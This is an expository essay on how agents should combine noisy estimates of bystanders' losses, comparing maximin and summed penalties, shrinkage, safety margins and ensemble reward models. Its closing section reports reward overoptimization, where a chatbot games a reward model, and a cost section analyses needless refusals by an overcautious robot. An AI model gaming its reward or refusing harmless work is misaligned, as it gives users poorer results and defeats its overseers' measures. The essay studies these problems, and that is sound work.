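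One version of the training gave more weight to whichever domain was doing worst. At each step, it multiplied each domain's weight by e^(ηℓ), then rescaled the weights to add up to one. Here ℓ is the domain's estimated loss relative to its early level, and η sets the speed of adjustment. In the training run that Chen and colleagues analyzed, the worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps. Excluding a period when the loss for code spiked, the gap between the worst domain and the next was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise on 54% of steps.

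The loss for code rose to about 30 times its usual level within a dozen steps, and the weight on code rose from 0.30 to 0.56. That weight stayed high until the end of training, although code was no longer the worst domain. Each new set of weights builds on the previous one, so an extreme observation stays in the total. Ordinary errors also accumulate, and if they are independent, their combined effect after 100 steps is typically ten times that of a single error.

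The accumulated errors also give extra weight to the noisiest domain. Chen and colleagues model each estimated loss as the true loss multiplied by e^ξ, where the error ξ averages zero, so the multiplier averages more than one. If ξ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate is 13% too high on average, and a domain with noisy estimates looks worse than an equally bad domain with precise ones. An agent that adds up repeated loss estimates with errors of this kind would likewise overestimate harm more for bystanders it knows less about.

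Despite these problems, the version that favored the worst domain did better than a fixed mixture of the three domains on all six benchmarks. It closed 104% of the gap between the original model and its teachers, slightly surpassing the teachers overall, while the fixed mixture closed 84%. A third version, which limited the influence of noise and spikes, closed 118%. Favoring the worst domain therefore helped, even though instability reduced the gain.

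Chen and colleagues also tested their improved version by adding noise to the code teacher's scores from step 30 on, which raised the measured loss for code to about 2.5 times its normal level. Over the next 30 steps, code's share of training differed by only 0.011 on average from its share in a run without the noise. A competing method that favors fast-improving domains shifted much of its training from code to mathematics. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on the simpler rule that favors the worst domain.

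Requiring a clear margin before any change can also reduce switching. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often a model solves them, and train more on groups with high losses. A problem changes groups only if its average success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin, so problems near a boundary don't move back and forth by chance. For models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the whole method raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 9% to 13%, relative to training on all problems equally.

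### Training for the worst-off group of users

The closest counterpart to a maximin penalty in language model training protects groups of people rather than skills. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If most of these people have the same preferences, a single reward model mainly learns those preferences.

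*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits a separate reward model for each group, after inferring each person's group from their choices. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest estimated reward and updates the chatbot using only that group's reward model.

"MaxMin-RLHF" tested its method on Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate users with two opposing tastes. The chatbot trained with the method beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's taste and 60% judged by the second's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model, on data where the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, scored 55% and 45%. With only 50 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about seven points. The second chatbot had no separate estimate for each group, so the test doesn't compare a maximum with a sum of the same estimates.

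The advantage can disappear when there is little data on the worst-off group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) varied the minority's share of the training data. In one experiment, a small model wrote film reviews for a majority that wanted short ones and a minority that mostly wanted positive ones. As the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.67 to 0.59. A model trained with the true rewards scored 0.81.

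A second experiment used school mathematics problems, with a minority that preferred long explanations. This table shows how often each method's answers scored higher than those of a model trained with the true rewards, under the minority's scoring rule. The alternative method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everybody's data to learn what the groups have in common.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
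|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% | 29% |
| 15% | 31% | 25% |
| 20% | 32% | 23% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better when the minority supplied at least 15% of the data. Below that, its scores were erratic, and it scored lower at 5% than at 1%. The maximin objective was the same throughout, so errors in the minority's reward estimates probably caused the weak results.

Mukherjee and colleagues also calculated how much data is enough to identify the worst-off group. The amount grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between that group and the next on a measure of how varied their preferred answers are. Halving the gap multiplies the amount by about 16. This is an upper limit, so less data may be enough in practice. When the robot compares two flatmates' average losses, four times as many observations are enough if the gap is halved.

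Even when the right group is flagged, ignoring everyone else can waste information. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained three small language models to predict the survey answers of different countries or of different groups of Americans. They compared three ways of combining the groups' rewards: the average, the minimum, and a weighted combination that favors groups whose past rewards were low. In the country tests, all three models scored higher with the weighted combination than with the minimum, both for the worst-off group and on average.

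The minimum sometimes did better than the weighted combination on other tests. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers of American groups, the minimum gave the worst-off group a higher score (0.294 against 0.285) but had a lower average (0.434 against 0.499). With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the minimum had the higher average on one task (0.823 against 0.780).

Part of the difference may come from smoothing. The weighted combination uses a running average in which the newest reward counts for 20%, which would reduce independent noise to a third of its original size. The minimum does not average over past rewards, and the group it selects can change from question to question. But the experiments do not separate the effect of noise from that of discarding the other groups' rewards.

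All of this evidence is indirect, because these systems learn from groups' rewards or from losses in different skills, whereas a penalized agent estimates how much an action will harm each bystander. Alamdari and colleagues studied such an agent, but they gave it either correct value functions or deliberately wrong ones and did not test correct ones with random errors added.

### Serious harm that a sum overlooks

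A summed penalty avoids much of this instability, but it can make an agent act too readily. The agent may act for benefits that exist only in its estimates, or miss a serious harm to one person because errors in its estimates for everyone else hide it.

Suppose an action would make one of 100 people lose 30 minutes and not affect the other 99. The task reward is 20 points, β is one point per minute for either rule, and σ is two minutes. The sum of the estimates averages 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20, so a robot with a summed penalty takes the action 31% of the time. With a maximin penalty, it almost never does. If the action harmed nobody, the robot would take it 84% of the time with the summed penalty and nearly always with the maximin penalty. The maximin penalty is better in both cases because the reward is far above the maximin penalty that noise alone produces.

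Dividing the sum by 100 makes the noise small, but it also shrinks the penalty for harm to about 0.3 points, so the robot always acts.

Better estimates do not solve this problem if the total is the wrong target. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compared ways of aligning a model with 2,387 people in a dataset of preferences. The version with the highest total welfare left some of them with negative welfare. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevented this but lowered the average, and a stricter minimum lowered it further.

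### When caution is worth its cost

Alamdari and colleagues suggest that their worst-case rule may be useful for "avoiding rare disastrous outcomes". On this view, overcaution is acceptable because a needlessly untidy room is much less bad than a disaster. Whether this defense works depends on how much worse a disaster is and how often disasters occur.

Suppose a robot tidies a building with 100 residents. On 1% of occasions, tidying would make one resident lose 10 minutes (5σ) and miss the last train home. Otherwise it harms nobody. Leaving the building untidy for no reason counts as one unit of damage. The task reward offsets a loss of 5 minutes (2.5σ), so a robot with an ordinary maximin penalty refuses to tidy if any resident's estimated loss exceeds 2.5σ. If the designer subtracts the bias, which is also about 2.5σ for 100 people, the robot refuses only if an estimate exceeds 5σ. The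 table shows the total damage over 1,000 occasions under these and other rules, depending on how many units a missed train counts for.

| Rule | Needless refusals | Missed harms | Cost if a missed train costs 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tidy | 0% | 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Refuse if the sum exceeds 16.4σ | 5% | 87% | 140 | 8,800 | 87,000 |
| Refuse if the largest estimate exceeds 5σ | under 0.01% | 50% | 50 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
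| Refuse if it exceeds 3.28σ | 5% | 4% | 54 | 460 | 4,100 |
| Refuse if it exceeds 2.5σ | 46% | 0.3% | 460 | 490 | 790 |
| Never tidy | 100% | 0% | 990 | 990 | 990 |

The ordinary maximin penalty does better than the version without the bias once the harm from a missed train exceeds about 90 units. But a threshold of 3.28σ does better still until that harm reaches about 1,100 units. If harm occurs on 10% of occasions instead of 1%, the 1,100-unit figure falls to about 100. The maximin penalty's caution is therefore justified for harms that are very severe or fairly common, but for milder and rarer ones the robot refuses far too often.

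The best threshold for the largest estimate also rises with the number of bystanders, because more people produce more false alarms. If a missed train counts as a loss of 1,000 units and the overall chance of harm stays at 1%, the best threshold is about 2.5σ with ten residents, 2.9σ with 100 and 3.3σ with 1,000. The ordinary maximin penalty keeps the threshold at 2.5σ, which is about right for ten people. With 1,000, the robot refuses 99.8% of harmless actions, and its total loss is 990 units, compared with about 650 at the best threshold.

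Refusing this often would be reasonable if each additional resident added the same amount of risk. With 1,000 residents, tidying would then make somebody miss a train 10% of the time, and no threshold would do noticeably better than never tidying. A maximin penalty leads to the same refusals of harmless actions in both situations because it depends on the estimated losses, not on the prior probability of serious harm.

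## Shrinking the estimates, and the order of averaging and taking the maximum

A penalty built from raw estimates ignores what the agent already knew about how large losses usually are. Shrinkage uses that knowledge by pulling each estimate toward a prior mean, and it pulls harder the noisier the estimate is. Suppose that bystanders' true losses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that the error in bystander i's estimate Xᵢ is normal with standard deviation σᵢ. The true losses that could lie behind the estimate then average

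μ + wᵢ × (Xᵢ − μ), where wᵢ = s² / (s² + σᵢ²).

This figure is the posterior mean. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a perfect estimate and approaches zero as the error grows. The uncertainty that remains after shrinking has a standard deviation of σᵢ√wᵢ.

The formula changes estimates most for people the robot hardly knows. In the example, the visitor lost no time and their estimate had an error size of 5 minutes, while the nine flatmates each lost 2 minutes and their estimates had an error size of 1. Suppose the robot's prior for losses has a mean of 2 minutes and a standard deviation of 1. The weight on the estimate is then 0.5 for a flatmate and 0.04 for the visitor, so an estimate of 4 minutes for a flatmate becomes 3, and an estimate of 8 minutes for the visitor becomes 2.2. The chance of flagging the visitor drops from 24% to under 1%, and the average of the largest estimate drops from 4.2 minutes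 to 2.7.

Smith and Winkler proposed choosing by posterior means to cure the optimizer's curse, and proved that this removes the expected disappointment. The proof relies on the agent knowing the estimates but not the true values. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated errors for fixed true values, whereas a posterior mean is right on average over all the true values that could have produced the agent's estimates. Those estimates also determine which option the agent picks, so the choice adds no information, and the chosen option's true value still equals its posterior mean on average.

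Shrinking the estimates corrects the misstated score for a summed penalty. Suppose ten actions have true totals that vary as much as the errors in their estimates. The lowest estimated total averages 2.18 standard deviations below the mean, but that action's true total averages only 1.09 below it. Shrinking halves each estimate's distance from the mean, so the estimate for that action also averages 1.09 below it.

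Shrinking the estimates corrects the optimizer's curse only if the prior is right. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 article, the true values must come from a known distribution. Shrinkage also changes the agent's choice only if some estimates are noisier than others, because shrinking them all by the same proportion preserves their order. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine each hold 45, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins.

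### Why the largest shrunk estimate is too low

Shrinking the estimates is not enough to correct a maximin penalty. Suppose ten bystanders have true losses with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The largest true loss is on average 1.54 above the average loss. The largest raw estimate is too high, at 2.18 above, and the largest shrunk estimate is too low, at 1.09 above.

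The flagged bystander's true loss does average 1.09, but the largest loss averages more, because the flagged bystander is often not the person who loses most. Berman and colleagues draw the same distinction for experiments. If losses average 3 minutes and both standard deviations are 2 minutes, a designer compensating the flagged person should expect to cover a loss of 5.2 minutes, while one scoring the action by its largest loss needs a figure that averages 6.1.

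Malinovsky and Rinott (2009), in *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model*, derive both biases from Jensen's inequality and note that they increase with group size. The table shows this increase when every standard deviation is 1.

| Bystanders | Largest raw estimate | Largest shrunk estimate | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
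| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The shrunk estimates are too low at the top because they are too close together. In this example, the raw estimates have a variance of 2, the true losses 1 and the shrunk estimates 0.5. In general, given the data, the variance among posterior means is never greater than the expected variance among the true values. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) traces this result to Thomas Louis, who proved it for normal distributions in 1984, and to Ghosh, who proved it for other distributions in 1992. Each posterior mean still has the smallest expected squared error of any single estimate of its own bystander's loss.

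Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, therefore looked for one set of estimates that would estimate each value well, rank the values well and reproduce their overall spread. No set can be best at all three, so they developed a compromise. But according to *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, such estimates are more sensitive than posterior means to a wrong assumption about the population.

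Malinovsky and Rinott offer a simpler correction that shrinks the estimates less. For groups of more than about 25, they recommend replacing the weight w with its square root. With equal standard deviations, w is 0.5 and √w is about 0.71. Multiplying 2.18 by √w gives 1.54, the correct average. But they assume that every estimate has the same error size, so their correction does not cover the visitor.

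Unequal errors also distort who gets flagged as worst-off: raw estimates flag poorly known people too often, and shrunk estimates flag them too rarely. Suppose the visitor's true loss comes from the same distribution as everyone else's, so the visitor is truly the worst-off of ten people 10% of the time. With error sizes of 5 for the visitor and 1 for the others, the visitor has the largest raw estimate 34% of the time and the largest shrunk estimate 0.7% of the time.

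### Averaging the largest loss

The correct score for a maximin objective is the posterior expectation of the maximum, which is the average of the largest loss over all the cases that the data leave open. Malinovsky and Rinott call the corresponding quantity the optimal predictor under squared error. It has no simple formula for more than two people, but an agent can calculate it by sampling:

1. For each bystander, work out the posterior distribution of the loss. In the normal case its mean is the shrunk estimate and its standard deviation is σᵢ√wᵢ.
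2. Draw one possible loss for every bystander from these distributions. If the errors or the true losses are related, draw all the losses jointly.
3. Record the largest loss in that draw.
4. Repeat many times and average the recorded figures.

Suppose three flatmates have posterior means of 2, 3 and 4 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 1 minute. One draw might give 2.4, 3.9 and 3.1, so the robot records the largest, 3.9. Another might give 1.2, 2.8 and 4.6, so it records 4.6. Over many draws, the recorded values average 4.2 minutes, while the largest posterior mean is 4. A thousand draws give this average to within about 0.03 minutes.

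In the example with ten bystanders, this score averages 1.54, as it should. It can also be well above every person's posterior mean. If ten people each have a posterior mean of 3 minutes and a remaining standard deviation of 1.4 minutes, the expected largest loss is 5.2 minutes. If the model is right, the person who loses most really does lose 5.2 minutes on average, so the gap is not an error like the upward bias of a raw maximum. If the robot instead knows that each person loses exactly 3 minutes, the posterior means are the same but the score is 3.

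Smith and Winkler's theorem also applies to this score, because the score is the posterior mean of the quantity the agent wants to minimize. An agent that picks the action with the lowest expected largest loss should therefore not be disappointed on average. But using too few draws can bring back a small version of the curse. With only 100 draws per action, the lowest of ten equal scores in the flatmate example would be about 0.13 minutes too low.

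The draws also show how often each bystander is worst off. The visitor is worst off in an average of 10% of draws, which is the correct share. An agent could use these shares to decide whose loss to investigate, rather than acting as though one person were certainly the worst-off.

### The largest expected loss or the expected largest loss

Taking the largest posterior mean and averaging the largest loss are also different moral rules. Welfare economists call the first ex ante egalitarianism, because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. They call the second ex post egalitarianism, because it compares how people end up in each possible outcome and then averages over outcomes.

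Suppose two flatmates would each lose 3.5 minutes under one arrangement of the kitchen. Under a second arrangement, one would lose 6 minutes and the other nothing, and the robot assigns each flatmate an equal chance of being the one who loses time. An ex ante rule minimizes the largest expected loss, which is 3.5 minutes for the first arrangement and 3 for the second, so it selects the second. An ex post rule minimizes the expected largest loss, which is 3.5 minutes for the first and 6 for the second, so it selects the first.

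Both flatmates have a lower expected loss under the second arrangement, so if that is all they care about, the ex post rule overrides a unanimous preference. Chances can also matter in themselves. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin for it is better than giving it to one of them outright. An ex ante rule can rank the coin toss higher, but an ex post rule ranks the two options equally because both end with one winner and one loser.

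Marc Fleurbaey, another economist, has defended the ex post view with an argument from full information. Whichever flatmate turns out to lose 6 minutes, an observer who knew the outcome and cared most about the worst-off would prefer the first arrangement. Because the observer would prefer it in every case, not knowing which case holds is no reason to choose the second.

The ex post view seems to fit errors in loss estimates better, because one of the flatmates already cannot reach the shelf and the robot just doesn't know which. If it keeps the second arrangement for 30 evenings, that person loses 180 minutes and the other loses nothing, compared with 105 minutes each under the first arrangement. The argument from fair chances doesn't apply to this kind of uncertainty, but it would apply if a fresh coin toss decided every evening who lost 6 minutes. The larger of the two totals would then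 average only about 103 minutes, and even an ex post rule applied to the whole month would narrowly accept the second arrangement.

The expected largest loss falls between the values given by Alamdari and colleagues' two rules. Their worst-off rule averages the guesses about each person before taking the maximum, so it is an ex ante rule. Their worst-case rule does no averaging. The table shows the loss under each rule for an action that gives each person an independent 1% chance of losing 60 minutes.

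| Score | Two people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expected loss (worst-off rule) | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Expected largest loss | 1.2 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Largest possible loss (worst-case rule) | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

With 100 people, somebody loses an hour 63% of the time, but the worst-off rule does not take this into account. Neither this rule nor the worst-case rule considers whether people's losses occur together. If a single cause determined whether all 100 people lost an hour or nobody did, the expected largest loss would be 0.6 minutes rather than 38. An agent therefore needs a joint distribution over everybody's losses to calculate the expected largest loss, whereas Alamdari and colleagues' worst-off rule uses a separate set of probabilities for each person.

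The order makes no difference to a plain sum, because the expected total equals the total of the expected losses whether or not the losses are related. Here the expected total is 1.2 minutes for two people and 60 minutes for 100.

Cutting losses off at zero makes the order matter for a sum too. Suppose ten people's true losses average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The true sum of harms, with gains counted as zero, averages 4.0. The same sum averages 5.6 when computed from the raw estimates and 2.8 when computed from the shrunk ones. The agent gets the right average by cutting off each possible loss before averaging. The negative-change rule of Alamdari and colleagues does this, so its expected harm is correct if its probabilities are correct.

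### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim accepts that the Bayesian method removes the curse, but objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. Ben-Haim instead proposes measuring how wrong the estimates could be before an option fails to meet a minimum requirement. For harm, a designer might require that nobody lose more than 10 minutes. If a flatmate's estimated loss is 4 minutes and the error scale is 1 minute, the margin for error is six times that scale. If a visitor's estimated loss is 3 minutes and the error scale is 5 minutes, the margin is only 1.4 times the scale. The agent would pick the action whose smallest margin is largest. This method requires error scales and a limit on acceptable loss, but no prior.

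One reply to the objection is that shrinkage can help without a correct prior. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, review a result that Charles Stein published in 1955. With three or more normal averages to estimate, some shrinkage estimators have a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are, and they can shrink toward any fixed point. The estimate for one unusual person can still get worse, because the improvement is in the total for the group.

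Another reply is to learn the prior from the estimates, an approach called empirical Bayes. If the estimates have a variance of 2 and their errors a variance of 1, the true losses must have a variance of about 1. But ten estimates are too few to measure the variance well. Their variance would typically fall between 1.1 and 2.9, which puts the weight w between 0.09 and 0.66 when it should be 0.5. A robot would do better to pool its estimates over many evenings and many actions, or to treat the prior's mean and spread as uncertain too, as a hierarchical model does.

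Technology companies now use these methods to evaluate online experiments, because they launch the product changes that performed best and so overestimate their effects. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested two versions on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated, comparing each estimate with the repeat measurement. Shrinking with one common prior reduced the average absolute error of the raw results by 12%, and their new method reduced it by 21%. The new method gives each experiment its own factor for widening or narrowing the prior, so an effect that stands out clearly shrinks less. In simulations the common prior did best when it was correct, but the new method held up better when the prior had the wrong mean or the true effects included more extreme values than expected.

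Mudd and colleagues also explain when shrinkage is not enough. If a company tests many different changes and estimates the effects of those it launches, shrinkage with a good prior is enough. If it tests the same change repeatedly and uses only the tests that went well, it still has to correct for the selection. A robot would have the same problem if it estimated the harm of one arrangement every evening and kept only the low estimates.

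The correction can be large. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used AI agents to improve the instructions of a mental-health chatbot over eight rounds, each time testing new versions on real users and usually keeping the best. The measured gains added up to a 29.4% rise in the share of users who returned the next day. Empirical Bayes shrinkage reduced this estimate to 13.2%. The share for the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, which fits the lower figure, although other changes to the app may have contributed.

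### People unlike the majority

Shrinkage assumes that a person the robot has little data on resembles the people it has plenty of data on. If the visitor actually loses 6 minutes while the nine flatmates lose 2 each, raw estimates flag the visitor 69% of the time. With the earlier prior (a mean of 2 minutes and a standard deviation of 1), shrunk estimates do so only 4% of the time. The shrunk estimate for the visitor is nearly always close to 2 minutes, so it almost never shows the harm. Its typical error is still smaller, at 3.9 minutes instead of 5, because it is less often very far off.

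A defender of shrinkage can answer that the problem is the prior, since it implies that only about three people in 100,000 would lose 6 minutes or more. The robot could use a separate prior for visitors, for example with a mean of 5 minutes and a standard deviation of 2. It would then flag the visitor over 99% of the time if the true loss is 6 minutes, but also 98% of the time if the true loss is zero. With so little data, the prior determines the result in both cases.

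The local factors of Mudd and colleagues would help less here than in their experiments. These factors preserve estimates that stand out from the rest by much more than their own error, and an estimate of 6 minutes with an error size of 5 does not. Averaging the largest loss accounts for the visitor's remaining uncertainty, but under the first prior that uncertainty is only about 1 minute, so the calculation still treats a loss of 6 minutes as nearly impossible.

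The formula assumes that errors spread the estimates out, but a language model's estimates may vary too little. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested gave answers that varied less than real people's. Shrinking such estimates further would push the few signs of unusual needs even closer to the average. Empirical Bayes could make this worse, because it would treat the low variance as evidence that everybody's loss is nearly the same.

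### When nobody can defend a prior

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a broader objection. A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is no easier to solve. The analyst argues that the Bayesian correction is often unrealistic because it requires precise probabilities that people have no reliable way to produce. One example is a program to treat mild worm infections. Its estimated benefits were extrapolated from a study in a place with much heavier infections and additional types of worm, and the analyst doubts that even careful people can choose the right discounts for such differences. The analyst suggests favoring options that look good under several models and being skeptical of those that look good under only one.

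Critics replied that counting models has its own curse, because an option that looks good under the most models probably does so partly by luck, so its count will be too high, just as the highest estimate is. They also argued that a prior that is hard to defend is equally hard to attack, and that someone who refuses to state one still has to choose. The analyst answered that the curse remains a problem even if the estimates are unbiased.

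The critics are right that an agent has to weigh its evidence somehow, and taking raw estimates at face value amounts to assuming that losses of any size are equally likely. But the objection is right that calculation has a limit. The two priors for the visitor lead to flagging rates of 4% and over 99%, and calculating more carefully with either one will not show which is right. Calculating with both at least shows that the answer depends on the prior. Under the first prior, the robot would need 25 times as many observations of the visitor to give the visitor's estimate the same weight as a flatmate's.

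## Adding safety margins and collecting more data

When nobody can justify a prior for a person's loss, the agent can instead assume that the loss is as large as the data reasonably allow. In this approach, called pessimistic scoring, the agent replaces each loss estimate Xᵢ with an upper confidence bound, Xᵢ + kσᵢ, where σᵢ is the error size and k sets the width of the margin. The agent then adds the bounds or takes the largest.

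Cousins proved that when a score is computed from upper bounds on people's losses, the true penalty lies below it with high probability. This holds for any rule whose penalty never falls when one person's loss rises. Sums and maximums are both such rules, so the score can be too low only if at least one true loss exceeds its bound. With ten bystanders, a designer who accepts a 5% risk of this can let each bound fail 0.5% of the time, which takes a margin of 2.6σ if the errors are normal.

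The guarantee covers every action at once, so it still holds after the agent picks the action with the lowest score. This protects the agent from the optimizer's curse but needs a larger margin. Ten actions that each affect ten people require 100 bounds, so keeping the same overall risk raises the margin to 3.3σ.

For a maximin penalty on a single action, only the bound for the person who truly loses most has to hold, because the largest bound is at least as high as that one. A margin of 2σ is therefore enough 97.7% of the time, however many bystanders there are.

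### What the margin costs

When an action harms none of ten people, adding a safety margin of 2σ raises the average maximin penalty from 1.54σ to 3.54σ. In the kitchen where ten people each lose 3 minutes and σ is 2 minutes, the same margin raises the average penalty from 6.1 to 10.1 minutes.

For a summed penalty, the size of the safety margin depends on which errors the designer wants to guard against. A margin of 2σ for each of ten people adds 20σ to the total, which allows for every estimate being far too low at the same time. If the errors are independent, the true total exceeds the resulting score less than once in a billion times. The designer can instead add a single margin for the error in the total. That error has a standard deviation of 3.16σ, so a margin of two standard deviations adds only 6.3σ. The table shows how the margin on the total grows when the errors are correlated.

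| Correlation between errors | Margin on the total, 10 people | Margin on the total, 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3σ | 20σ |
| 0.1 | 8.7σ | 66σ |
| 0.5 | 14.8σ | 142σ |
| 1 | 20σ | 200σ |

The margin in the last row equals the total of separate margins for each person. A margin that large is justified if one mistake could affect everybody's estimate, for example because a single language model stands in for all the bystanders. The smaller margin is justified if the designer has good evidence that the errors are nearly independent. With 100 people, even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the margin needed, so a designer who wrongly assumes independence gets much less protection than intended.

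Another method is to use the highest total within an uncertainty set, a region around the estimates that contains the true losses with a stated probability. For ten independent normal errors of equal size, a ball with a radius of 4.3σ contains the true losses 95% of the time. The highest total in the ball is 13.5σ above the estimated total, whereas a 95% bound on the total alone adds 5.2σ. The ball adds a larger margin because it also covers every other way of weighting the ten people's losses.

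A margin on the total also corrects one weakness of the summed penalty, by turning the robot's preference for uncertain actions into an aversion to them. When five harmless actions affected two people each and five affected 100 each, the robot picked an action affecting 100 people 94% of the time, because the totals for those actions varied more. Adding two standard deviations to each total reduces this to 14%. In the example where half of the actions affected one poorly known person, the margin reduces the share of choices that affect such a person from 76% to 30%.

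### Whether a maximum needs a margin as well

Adding a margin to the largest estimate can be overcautious, because that estimate may already be too high. When ten people have equal losses, the largest estimate is almost certainly too high, so the robot could subtract 0.65σ from it and the result would still be at least the true loss 95% of the time. But if one person's loss is far above the rest, the largest estimate is essentially that person's, which is too low half the time. The robot then needs to add a margin of 1.64σ to reach 95%.

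A fixed margin is therefore too large in the first case and reasonable in the second. With shrunk estimates, the double counting largely disappears. In the earlier example of ten people with posterior means of 3 minutes, the largest loss averages 5.2 minutes. Adding two posterior standard deviations to each mean gives a score of 5.8 minutes, which the largest loss exceeds about 21% of the time. For 95% protection, the robot can reuse the draws from which it calculates the average largest loss and take the 95th percentile instead, which here is 6.6 minutes.

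Margins also change whom the robot flags. In the earlier example, nine flatmates each lose 2 minutes and a visitor loses none, with error sizes of 1 for each flatmate's estimate and 5 for the visitor's. A margin of two error sizes adds 2 minutes to each flatmate's estimate and 10 to the visitor's. This raises the chance of flagging the visitor from 24% to about 82%, and the average penalty from 4.2 minutes to 10.5. If the visitor really loses 6 minutes, the robot with this margin flags them 98% of the time. The margin makes the robot less likely to overlook someone whose loss is poorly known, but only by treating nearly every such person as the worst-off.

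### Allocation when people's benefits are uncertain

In *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty* (2024), Lobo, Payan and colleagues, including Cousins, tested both kinds of rule on a real allocation problem, assigning reviewers to papers submitted to three AAMAS conferences. They used statistical models to predict how well each reviewer suited each paper. Each conference had four groups of papers. The papers correspond to bystanders, but they receive benefits instead of harms, so the counterpart of the maximin penalty is the welfare of the worst-off group.

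They compared two ways of being cautious. The first optimizes the worst case in an uncertainty set. For group welfare, they assumed that any plausible value for one group can occur with any plausible values for the others. They proved that in the worst case, every group then has its lowest plausible value, so this approach is the same as Cousins's method of bounding each group before combining. The assumption is more pessimistic than statistical independence would justify, because independent errors are rarely all at their worst at once.

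The second way optimizes the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. Finance researchers call this average the conditional value at risk. For a sum with normal errors, it equals the expected total minus a multiple of the total's standard deviation, so this is a margin on the total rather than on each person. The multiple is 2.1 for the worst 5% of outcomes and 2.7 for the worst 1%.

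The table gives results for the 2015 conference. Each figure is a percentage of the best value that any of the six assignments achieved, using the models' central predictions.

| What the assignment optimizes | Total welfare | Welfare of the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted total | 100% | 100% |
| Predicted worst-off group | 97% | 100% |
| Total in the worst 1% of outcomes | 100% | 99% |
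| Worst-off group in the worst 1% of outcomes | 98% | 99% |
| Total in the worst case | 92% | 90% |
| Worst-off group in the worst case | 89% | 85% |

Guarding against the worst 1% of outcomes led to almost no loss, while guarding against the worst case led to a loss of 8% to 15%. Only the two assignments that guarded against the worst case had worst-case welfare above zero. Optimizing the worst-case total did at least as well on every measure as optimizing the worst-case group, including on the worst-case welfare of the worst-off group, although some gaps were small relative to the variation between runs.

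The data contained little noise, and the assignment with the highest predicted total was already good for every group, so the test barely distinguishes the sum from the maximin rule. When Lobo and colleagues artificially increased the noise, average welfare in the worst 1% of outcomes fell under both rules, more sharply for the worst-off group than for the total. They did not apply the maximin rule to individual papers. With many papers and real uncertainty, some paper always has a plausible value of zero, so every assignment would get the same worst-case score. A maximin penalty with wide margins has a similar problem when there are many bystanders.

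The example that Lobo and colleagues use to introduce their second method does not work. In it, two people each receive one of two items and either like it or not. The assignment they reject has a 4% chance of satisfying neither person and a 64% chance of satisfying both. The one they recommend has a 5% chance of satisfying neither and a 45% chance of satisfying both. The rejected assignment is better in both respects, so caution cannot justify choosing the other one.

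### Several guesses about one preference

Language model research has compared averages with extremes in a more controlled way. A chatbot trained to produce answers that a reward model scores highly will eventually produce answers that score higher than they should. Its score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls, which researchers call overoptimization. One defense is to train several reward models and combine their scores.

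In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained groups of five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger model supplied the "true" scores. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In one test, they generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score. With accurate training labels, all three methods avoided overoptimization. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, using the mean led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

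This result differs from the earlier ones, in which noise was a reason to prefer averages, probably because the five errors were not independent, normal and equal in size. If they had been, the mean should have chosen better, because its standard deviation would be 0.45σ and the minimum's 0.67σ. The minimum would also be 1.16σ too low on average, but this bias would be the same for every answer and wouldn't affect the choice. If one model overrates a bad answer by ten points, the mean rises by two points and the minimum might not rise at all. A search through thousands of answers will find such cases.

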